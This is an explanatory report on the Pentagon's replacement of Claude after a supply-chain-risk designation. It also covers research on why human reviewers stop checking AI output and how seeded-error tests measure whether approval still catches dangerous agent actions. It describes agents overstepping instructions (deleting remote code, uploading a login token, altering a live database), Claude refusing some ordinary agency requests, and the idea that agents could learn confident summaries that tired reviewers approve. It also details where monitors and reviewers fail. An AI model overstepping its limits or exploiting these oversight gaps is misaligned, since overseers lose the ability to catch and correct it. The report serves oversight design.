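A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on secure military networks, told Scientific American that replacing the model itself was simple. Several civilian agencies cut Claude off within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. But switching off a chatbot is easier than replacing a model that other software relies on, and the Department of Defense had built a lot on Claude.

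Claude's most important link was to Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyze intelligence and choose targets. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Maven used many prompts and automated workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to switch to another model and rebuild parts of its software. Any replacement also needed security approval, and Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, said that even installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months".

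Claude was the only model on the classified networks, so the department had no replacement ready. In June it was still testing candidates from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Staff also had to drop habits they had formed while using Claude. Each model makes different mistakes, and people who use one for months learn which answers to check. Kahn worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones, which would slightly raise the risk of automation bias early on.

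A more accurate replacement for Claude could be more dangerous for a while if analysts kept checking where Claude tended to make mistakes. In a hypothetical example, Claude makes 10 errors in 1,000 summaries, and 8 of them are in the fifth of summaries that an experienced analyst has learned to check. The analyst catches those 8 and misses 2. A new model makes only 5 errors, but they are spread evenly, so an analyst who checks the same fifth catches 1 and misses 4, twice as many as before.

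Some staff deliberately delayed removing Claude. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to drag out the phase-out in the hope of a settlement. A settlement was a real possibility. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, his negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Dario Amodei that "we are very close here". Staff who complied sometimes went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. A senior official had some sympathy for developers who had lost Claude Code, but said they should not have relied on a single tool.

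### What was still in use after the deadline

The department missed its 180-day deadline. On 10 September, nine days after it passed, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said everything on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

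After an appeals court upheld one of the designations on 25 September, a spokesperson announced that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Several people familiar with the matter said the department had still been using Claude the week before for research, analysis and intelligence gathering, according to *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, the Polish broadcaster TVN24's summary of a BBC report. One of them said that staff had used Anthropic's tools, including its newer Mythos models, throughout the dispute.

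According to MeriTalk, the halt came eight months after the designation, about two months later than planned but much sooner than Saunders's 12 to 18 months. The 90% figure is less reliable because it came from the official responsible for the move, who did not explain whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. The BBC's sources were anonymous, but their account is consistent with his because the remaining use could have been outside Maven.

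### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, because Hegseth had relied on separate laws.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| **Who can pose the risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Words in dispute** | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
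| **Ruling** | Struck down, 27 August | Upheld 2 to 1, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the law allowed. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier, but objected to the much wider penalties. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

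The appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, so the removal of Claude continued. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that it made no difference under the law that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions" (quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*, 2026). He thought the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". He also accepted its preference for a clean break over a slow review of every system that used Claude.

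Henderson read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, which include sabotage and malice. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

The difference between the laws explains why one designation could be blocked and the other left in place. It does not explain the courts' disagreement over whether this was retaliation, as Lin found, or only a contract dispute, as Katsas found.

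The majority's reading could also discourage suppliers from correcting their own products. According to a lawyers' analysis in the National Law Review, a developer that can send out software updates could count as a supply chain risk, because an update can change how a program works. AI developers need updates to repair faulty models. The danger is easy to exaggerate, since the government would still have to find that excluding the supplier was necessary, but a cautious supplier might promise fewer changes.

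On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's argument that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers nearly every contractor. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court takes the case, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

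### Who was overseeing whom

The department saw the dispute as a company trying to oversee the military. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*). Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports that Anthropic put in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei told the department before the ban that he did not object to that use.

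Anthropic saw its limits as safeguards, saying that Claude could not yet be trusted to run weapons by itself and that AI made surveillance of Americans possible in ways existing law was not written to address. The limit on weapons also kept a person in the decision to attack, which directly protected human oversight. In March, at least, the dispute was about the future. Kahn said that Claude worked more like a chatbot than an agent and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

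Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or switch off a deployed model, so neither description fits what it could do. If the department had broken the limits, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from someone else. This makes Hegseth's talk of "veto power" hard to accept, but it also means the limits protected against abuse less than they appeared to.

Anthropic did have influence through training. In 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, the model refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem, and there is no sign of malice in the court record. Still, an unexpected refusal is more serious in a military operation than in an office, and a commander has good reason to want to know in advance what the model might refuse.

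The department has a strong case that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the country uses force. Anthropic has a stronger case on whether its model is reliable, because it knows how Claude fails. Reliability is a factual question, and the department already tested each new Claude model before using it, so an agreed test might have settled part of the argument about weapons. It would not have settled the argument about surveillance, which Anthropic opposed as a violation of fundamental rights, however well the model performed.

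### Did the contracts go to suppliers with fewer limits?

If the department buys only from suppliers that accept any lawful use, firms with stricter terms will lose defence work to firms with looser ones. Hegseth set out this selection pressure in a memo, though such pressures are usually unwritten.

Within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks, which fits the claim that competition weakens oversight. But according to Scientific American, OpenAI at first accepted the department's demand and then, after a backlash from the public and its own staff, hastily added the surveillance limits that Anthropic had wanted. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he was not neutral, having just lost the business to OpenAI. If the department accepted a limit from OpenAI much like one it had refused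 from Anthropic, the terms alone do not explain why OpenAI got the work and Anthropic lost it. Retaliation, which Lin found, would explain it, but the D.C. Circuit rejected that explanation.

Google and xAI also signed agreements with the department during the litigation. Because they signed after Hegseth's January order, they presumably accepted its wording. Their contracts may still include limits, since OpenAI accepted the wording and negotiated some.

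The designation probably put more pressure on other suppliers than the lost contract did. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, while Anthropic gave the court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A supplier that could afford to lose one military customer might not risk losing every company that works for the military. Lin's ruling reduced this threat by blocking the broadest ban. But the National Law Review notes that the rules on what counts as defence work are vague, so some contractors may drop Anthropic entirely to be safe.

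Outside defence, the pressure was much weaker. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen to more than $900 billion since the exclusion. Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company. There is good evidence that broader terms helped suppliers win military contracts, but little evidence that firms with stricter terms were disappearing.

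### What it took to leave

Neither the department nor Anthropic has published the total cost of the move, which would include Palantir's rebuilding, the new security approvals and the hours staff spent relearning their work. Michael said the transition had "been great", that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that xAI's Grok was faster than both. But in March an IT contractor had called Claude the best model and said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both could have been right, since the rival models improved over the six months in between. Another official told Vincent in September that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, but much of that gap came from features the government's platform lacked.

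Few customers could leave as fast as the Pentagon did. The president had ordered the change, three large developers wanted the work, and Anthropic kept serving the department in the meantime. Hegseth had demanded up to six months of continued service, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move. If Anthropic had given the 76 days' notice that OpenAI gave Cursor, the department would have lost Claude months before it finished replacing it.

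Michael had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", yet Reuters reported that the military used Claude in the war with Iran while the removal was under way. The department could accept this because the threat, if there was one, was what Anthropic might do later. If the model itself had had a dangerous defect, commanders would have had to choose between using a tool they knew was faulty and doing the work in a spreadsheet.

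Michael now says that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any developer can fall behind. The department is moving to several models, but this will make replacing one easier only if staff keep their important workflows running on more than one. If Maven's new prompts work only with ChatGPT, the department will still find it hard to leave OpenAI, even with more suppliers.

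## Why people stop checking a system that is usually right

An organisation that could easily replace its AI supplier has no reason to until somebody notices the system's mistakes. The people responsible for noticing them often stop looking, especially after a long run of correct results. Psychologists have studied at least five ways this happens, some within minutes and others over weeks. Even someone with perfect attention may sensibly decide to stop checking once errors are rare enough.

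### Five ways to miss an error

To measure habituation, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, recorded people's brain activity and eye movements as they viewed computer security warnings over a five-day working week. Participants' attention fell over the week, though it recovered at least partly between days. In a second, three-week experiment, phone users increasingly ignored warnings about app permissions, but they ignored fewer when the warnings kept changing in appearance.

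Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied the reminders that 112 primary care clinicians received from electronic medical records. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during a patient's visit, and 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share that were repeats. But newly introduced reminders did not lose their effect over time, so the clinicians may have been overloaded rather than habituated. An AI agent that asks permission for every command risks both overloading and habituating the person who reviews its requests.

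People also become less attentive during a long watch for rare events, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In 1943 the British military asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). Over a two-hour watch, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*).

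Researchers still disagree about why people detect fewer signals the longer they watch. Watchers may get worse at telling a signal from its background, become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or stop looking for a while. Hemmerich and colleagues cite recent studies that mainly support the last two explanations. Critics have pointed out that realistic simulations of radar and sonar work often showed no such decline. Mackworth's result therefore applies best to monotonous monitoring, and less clearly to someone reading an agent's varied plans.

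People miss rare targets even when they have unlimited time to look. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search artificial images of baggage for weapons and tools. When half the images contained a target, the volunteers missed about 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed about 30%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports this as a fourfold increase. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect. One explanation, which *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes, is that people who rarely find anything give up each search sooner.

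This effect is hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that improved detection was short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms.

In a test of automation complacency, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers a flight simulation in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system dealt with engine faults. The volunteers noticed only about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. There was no such difference when monitoring the engine was the only task, which suggests that the volunteers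 with several tasks had moved their attention to the work that seemed to need it more.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found something similar among professional recruiters, who used AI to judge job applicants' mathematical ability from their résumés. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* reports that recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did worse than those with the weaker AI. Dell'Acqua published the study as a working paper, so it deserves less weight than the many laboratory studies.

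Dratsch and colleagues (2023) studied automation bias by having radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong (also cited in *The Institutional Window*, 2026). Even the most experienced readers were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment shows how closely readers followed the suggestions, but it can't show how much worse the suggestions made them overall because it didn't test anyone without them.

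Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that both depend on where people direct their attention, and that both affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not cure complacency. Neither training nor instructions reliably prevent automation bias, so telling staff to be careful is a weak safeguard.

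| Mechanism | Within a session | Over weeks or months |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation to warnings | Response weakens as warnings repeat | Builds up, with some recovery between days |
| Vigilance decrement | Most of the fall comes in the first half hour | Each watch starts afresh after a rest |
| Missing rare targets | Appears once people learn that targets are rare | Lasts as long as targets stay rare |
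| Automation complacency | Can appear after about 20 minutes | Probably deepens, but most experiments last only hours |
| Automation bias | Can appear with the first wrong suggestion | Can grow as people come to rely on the system |

A break helps most with the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during long periods of monitoring, but it will do little for someone who has learned over six months that the system is almost never wrong.

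### When a check costs more than it saves

A person who weighs costs and benefits will check an output when

error rate × chance of catching an error × loss from an error > cost of a check

A hypothetical firm uses an AI agent that makes an error in 5% of its actions. A reviewer catches 80% of the errors, each uncaught error loses the firm $500, and each check costs $4 of the reviewer's time. A check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $500 = $20, so the firm should check every action. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.5%, a check is worth only $2 and the firm should stop checking. Checks break even at an error rate of 1%.

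A more reliable agent will probably get more work. Suppose the firm raises its use from 100 actions a day to 2,000.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a day | 100 | 2,000 |
| Error rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Errors a day | 5 | 10 |
| Value of a check | $20 | $2 |
| Does the firm check? | Yes | No |
| Uncaught errors a day | 1 | 10 |

Although the model is ten times more reliable, ten times as many errors get through because the firm has stopped checking. The firm still has no reason to regret that decision, since the combined cost of checking and uncaught errors has fallen from $9 to $2.50 per action. But if the errors fall on customers, ten customers a day now suffer instead of one.

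Checking is worth more if a few errors are very expensive. If one error in a hundred costs $50,000 and the rest still cost $500, the average loss is $995. A check is then worth 0.005 × 0.8 × $995 = $3.98, so checking roughly breaks even.

A reviewer is unlikely to learn this from experience. At 100 actions a day, a reviewer would encounter a $50,000 error about once in 200 working days, and has a 54% chance of encountering none in the first 125. To a reviewer who has encountered none, errors seem to cost $500 each, so checking looks like a waste of time. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors now that they are rare. If that share falls to 40%, a check is worth only about $2, even counting the expensive errors.

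The firm can do much better if it knows where the expensive errors occur. Suppose they all involve payments, which make up 200 of the 2,000 daily actions, and ordinary errors are spread evenly across all actions. Checking a payment is then worth about $22, and checking any other action is worth about $2. The firm should check every payment and leave the other actions unchecked.

Models of rational workers predict a sudden drop in effort as an AI becomes more reliable, though real people do not calculate their effort so precisely. In one version of the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), the drop occurs when reliability passes a threshold.

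### Why vigilance becomes expensive to buy

Usually an employee checks the AI's work, but the firm or its customers bear the loss from errors, so the firm must give the employee a reason to check. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that providing this incentive becomes more expensive as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose a careful check takes effort that the reviewer values at $1, and the firm pays a bonus for each output that turns out to be correct. Checking raises the chance of a bonus by the error rate times the share of errors the reviewer catches. If 5% of outputs are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of those errors, the increase is four percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $25 to make the effort worthwhile. At a 0.5% error rate the bonus must be at least $250, and at 0.05% it must be at least $2,500. The firm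 would also pay this bonus for almost every output, because the AI is nearly always right even when nobody checks.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, then as the AI's error rate p falls, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/p. A more elaborate bonus might slow this increase, but no rule based only on accuracy can stop it. Random spot checks don't help either, because most of the outputs the firm checks would have been correct anyway.

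The proof assumes that a reviewer's pay for a task cannot be negative, which rules out fines. In practice, the threat of losing a job works somewhat like a fine, and many people take pride in careful work. So the cost is probably lower than the formula implies, though it should still rise as errors become rarer.

Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for catching seeded errors. If the invented firm plants errors in 2% of outputs and pays $62.50 for each one caught, a reviewer who checks every output earns an average bonus of $1 per output, however reliable the AI is. This works only if reviewers cannot easily tell planted errors from real ones.

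According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm without such a scheme may delay adopting better AI, adopt it but stop overseeing it and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. A firm under pressure from cheaper rivals seems most likely to accept the failures, particularly if customers bear much of the harm. Wharton recommends choosing AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look. The payments in the example show why this would help.

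### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing an AI agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. The calculation, however, holds the reviewer's ability fixed.

The user of an AI agent must pursue a goal while also judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. This requires following plans, tool use and pages of reasoning that the agent produces faster than anyone can read them. Repeated requests for approval lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. As users do less of the work themselves, they also lose track of the situation and become less able to intervene when something unusual happens.

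Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could make the agent harder to oversee. A developer that treats approvals as evidence of success and trains its agent on them may unintentionally teach it to write confident, simplified summaries that tired users approve quickly. Those summaries would make mistakes harder to spot, and the resulting approvals would go into the next round of training.

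Experiments support the claims that people accept wrong suggestions from AI and lose awareness of a situation when automation takes over. Experiments also show that people prefer and trust chatbots that flatter them, which makes the training problem more plausible. But the full cycle, from approvals by tired reviewers to a more persuasive agent, is still a hypothesis.

The paper's evidence that skills fade includes an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, and observational studies cannot establish cause as firmly as experiments can. Its evidence of reduced brain connectivity comes from people writing essays with a language model, a task quite unlike supervising an agent.

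The paper relies partly on self-reports from two blog posts and an anonymous Reddit post as evidence that staying engaged is difficult. One of the bloggers is a doctor who gave up an AI note-taking tool. Such accounts can reveal a problem early, but they are not evidence of how common it is, and people who dislike a tool may be more likely to write about it. The paper's central claim, that overseeing agents itself damages a person's ability to oversee them, is a reasonable inference from research on related tasks.

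Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while it is still working. This is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that people cannot adapt. They also cite the self-reports again, which adds little.

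Their proposed remedies target several of the five mechanisms. Breaks address fatigue, and asking users to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation may reduce automation bias. Fewer, better-chosen requests for approval should slow habituation. They warn that monitoring reviewers for signs of inattention is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse.

### The case for trusting a better system

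Relying more on a system that has improved can be the right response. For Gaube and colleagues, appropriate reliance includes trusting an AI system that works well and intervening when it is wrong. Human intervention can also introduce errors. In the example, a reviewer who checks all 2,000 actions catches 8 of the 10 errors. If the same reviewer wrongly changes 1% of the correct actions, that adds about 20 new errors, so checking leaves the firm worse off.

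There is evidence that people sometimes trust AI too little. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists in which an AI tool alone outperformed about three-quarters of them. Yet radiologists with access to the tool did no better on average than those without it, partly because they gave its predictions too little weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people under-respond to AI mainly because they are overconfident in their own judgement. It also found that people put in less effort when the AI is confident, so the same person can pay too little attention to a case and still give the AI's answer too little weight. The best arrangement it identified was to automate the cases in which the AI is confident and leave the uncertain ones to people.

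On this view, people who check less are making a mistake only if they fail to adjust when the system changes. That standard is fair, but people who no longer check are unlikely to meet it. If an update raised the hypothetical agent's error rate from 0.5% back to 5%, the firm would suffer 100 errors a day, costing at least $50,000. Checking everything would be worthwhile again, but a reviewer who had stopped checking would not know that the error rate had risen.

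In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), the psychologist Nicolas Spatola describes experiments in which people relied more on AI over time when it gave them direct answers. His results suggest that this habit made them less able to spot even obvious errors when the AI later gave wrong guidance. He also says that such reliance can be rational in offices that reward speed, where people have more to lose than gain by questioning the system.

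The firm could track the agent's error rate by checking a small random sample of its work. Checking 50 of the agent's 2,000 daily actions, at a cost of $200, would find about one error a week while the agent was working normally and about ten a week after the bad update. The firm could leave most of the agent's work unchecked and still learn within days that it needed to start checking again.

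## How to test whether human approval still catches errors

Checking a random sample of an agent's finished work shows how often the agent makes mistakes, but not whether the people approving its actions would stop a bad one. Their approval rate doesn't show this either.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves the other 970. A second reviewer rejects 30 requests at random without reading any, and on average stops about one dangerous request. Both reviewers approve 97% of requests, which is the right rate for this agent, but the first has a catch rate of 100% and the second has a catch rate of about 3%.

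In ordinary work an organisation seldom knows how many dangerous requests got through, so it needs seeded errors to calculate a catch rate.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large test of this kind. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew it only as a coding study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the request never ran anything dangerous.

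The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 11.5% to 15.7%, so bad luck cannot explain the low figure. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that reviews an agent's actions before they run. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
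| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16, so the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people.

The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue, habituation or differences between testers could each explain the fall. Testers who click quickly get through more requests, so they may be over-represented in the late results. Anthropic does not report how it chose when each dangerous command appeared, and that information would help to separate these explanations.

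Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it was testing its own product and published the results in the post announcing that automated approval would become the default. The testers had nothing to lose if a command deleted the code, since it wasn't theirs, and developers protecting their own work may be more careful. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more alert, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made them easier to spot. The experiment is good evidence that approval can fail badly, but not that every office should expect the same 13.6% figure.

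The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer who rejects everything would have a perfect catch rate. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

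In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's history. An attentive user has an advantage in these cases because they know what they meant by the request. Anthropic wrote that the classifier was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

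### Approval in ordinary work

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests according to Anthropic's March figures, and 97% according to those it published in August. If users caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, and rejected nothing else, a 3% rejection rate would mean that about 22% of all requests were dangerous (0.03 / 0.136). That is hard to believe, so most rejections probably have other reasons, such as the user preferring a different method.

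Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. They evidently still exercise judgement about the direction of the work. But they may reject a plan because it is slow or untidy, so this figure doesn't show how many harmful plans they would stop.

The approval rate also omits requests that users have turned off. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had set rules that let Claude run any or nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The approval rate therefore increasingly leaves out people who have tired of the requests.

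Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to letting Claude work and intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

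Anthropic's interpretation is plausible, but some of the rise in interruptions would happen even if nobody became more watchful. A user who approves each step has little reason to interrupt, because Claude already stops for approval. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with danger. According to The Decoder, users made 32% of them to correct Claude or supply technical information, and 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons in the same proportions, they correct or inform Claude this way in about 3% of turns. An interruption can fix a task that is going wrong, but it comes too late to prevent a deletion that takes a second.

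Independent surveys suggest that people watch an agent's actions less closely than the code it writes. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about seven types of action, such as running privileged commands or reading secret files. Sixty-four percent often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code afterwards does not make up for this, because an agent can send a secret file to a stranger without leaving a trace in the code.

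Knowing the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Most of the gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for heavier use of agents. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven types of action. The sample was not representative and the behaviour was self-reported, though few people have a reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

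People who approve AI agents' requests have a reason to exaggerate their care. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every 10 seconds.

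An experiment with people outside the software industry had a much better result. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided whether to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

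Yan's result is consistent with Anthropic's 13.6%. More than a third of the actions in Yan's test were overreaching, and people find common targets more easily than rare ones. The session was also short, and the requests described each action in plain language. Whether some of the actions overreached was a matter of taste. Most participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but 79% of those asked to approve each action refused to let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Yan's result suggests that people can judge an agent's actions reasonably well when they understand them and have not already reviewed 50 others.

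### Running the test in an organisation

An organisation can copy the main safety feature of Anthropic's design, which is to change only what the reviewer sees. The organisation's own incidents are a good source of seeded errors. Anthropic's internal log, for example, includes an agent that deleted remote copies of code after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's login token, and one that tried to alter a live database. The organisation can adapt such an action to the reviewer's current task and display it in place of a harmless request, such as one to read a project file. Only the harmless action runs, whatever the reviewer decides.

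Suppose 20 reviewers each handle 100 requests a day. If the organisation replaces 0.5% of those requests with planted errors, it plants 10 a day, and each reviewer sees one about every two days. Planting more would produce results sooner, but errors are easier to catch when they are more common. A catch rate measured when one request in ten is dangerous is therefore weak evidence of the catch rate when one in a thousand is.

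Software should schedule the tests at random, so that neither reviewers nor their managers can predict them. Staff should know that the tests happen, but not when. Reporting results by group instead of by name makes the tests less like surveillance and gives people less reason to warn each other.

The organisation should also record how long each decision takes. Yan's participants needed about 8 seconds per action when approving actions individually. If reviewers routinely approve a long technical command in one second, they cannot have read it. Decision times are available for every request, so they can give an earlier warning than the seeded errors. The median is better than the average, because requests left open during breaks raise the average. The organisation should also count how often reviewers reject ordinary, safe requests, since reviewers who reject almost everything will have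 a high catch rate.

The overall catch rate can hide a steep decline during the day, so the organisation should compare requests early and late in a session. To detect a fall as large as the one in Anthropic's experiment, from 17% to 5%, it needs about this many seeded errors in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.17 × 0.83 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.17 − 0.05)² ≈ 103

The value 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of reporting a difference that does not exist, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With 10 seeded errors a day, split evenly between the first 50 requests and the next 50, the test takes 21 working days. With only 20 errors per group, the organisation would expect three or four catches early in the session and one late, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

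Comparing new reviewers with long-serving ones takes more people as well as more seeded errors, because one careless reviewer can account for many of a group's misses. If each reviewer sees 10 seeded errors and the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, each group needs about 20 reviewers and 196 errors. A small organisation may have to test for several months or settle for detecting only very large differences.

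Reviewers may learn to recognise the seeded errors instead of becoming more careful. If every seeded error is a command that deletes something, they will look for deletions and may miss a command that copies customer data to a public site. The organisation can check for this by seeding a new kind of error. If the catch rate drops sharply, reviewers had learned to recognise the earlier errors.

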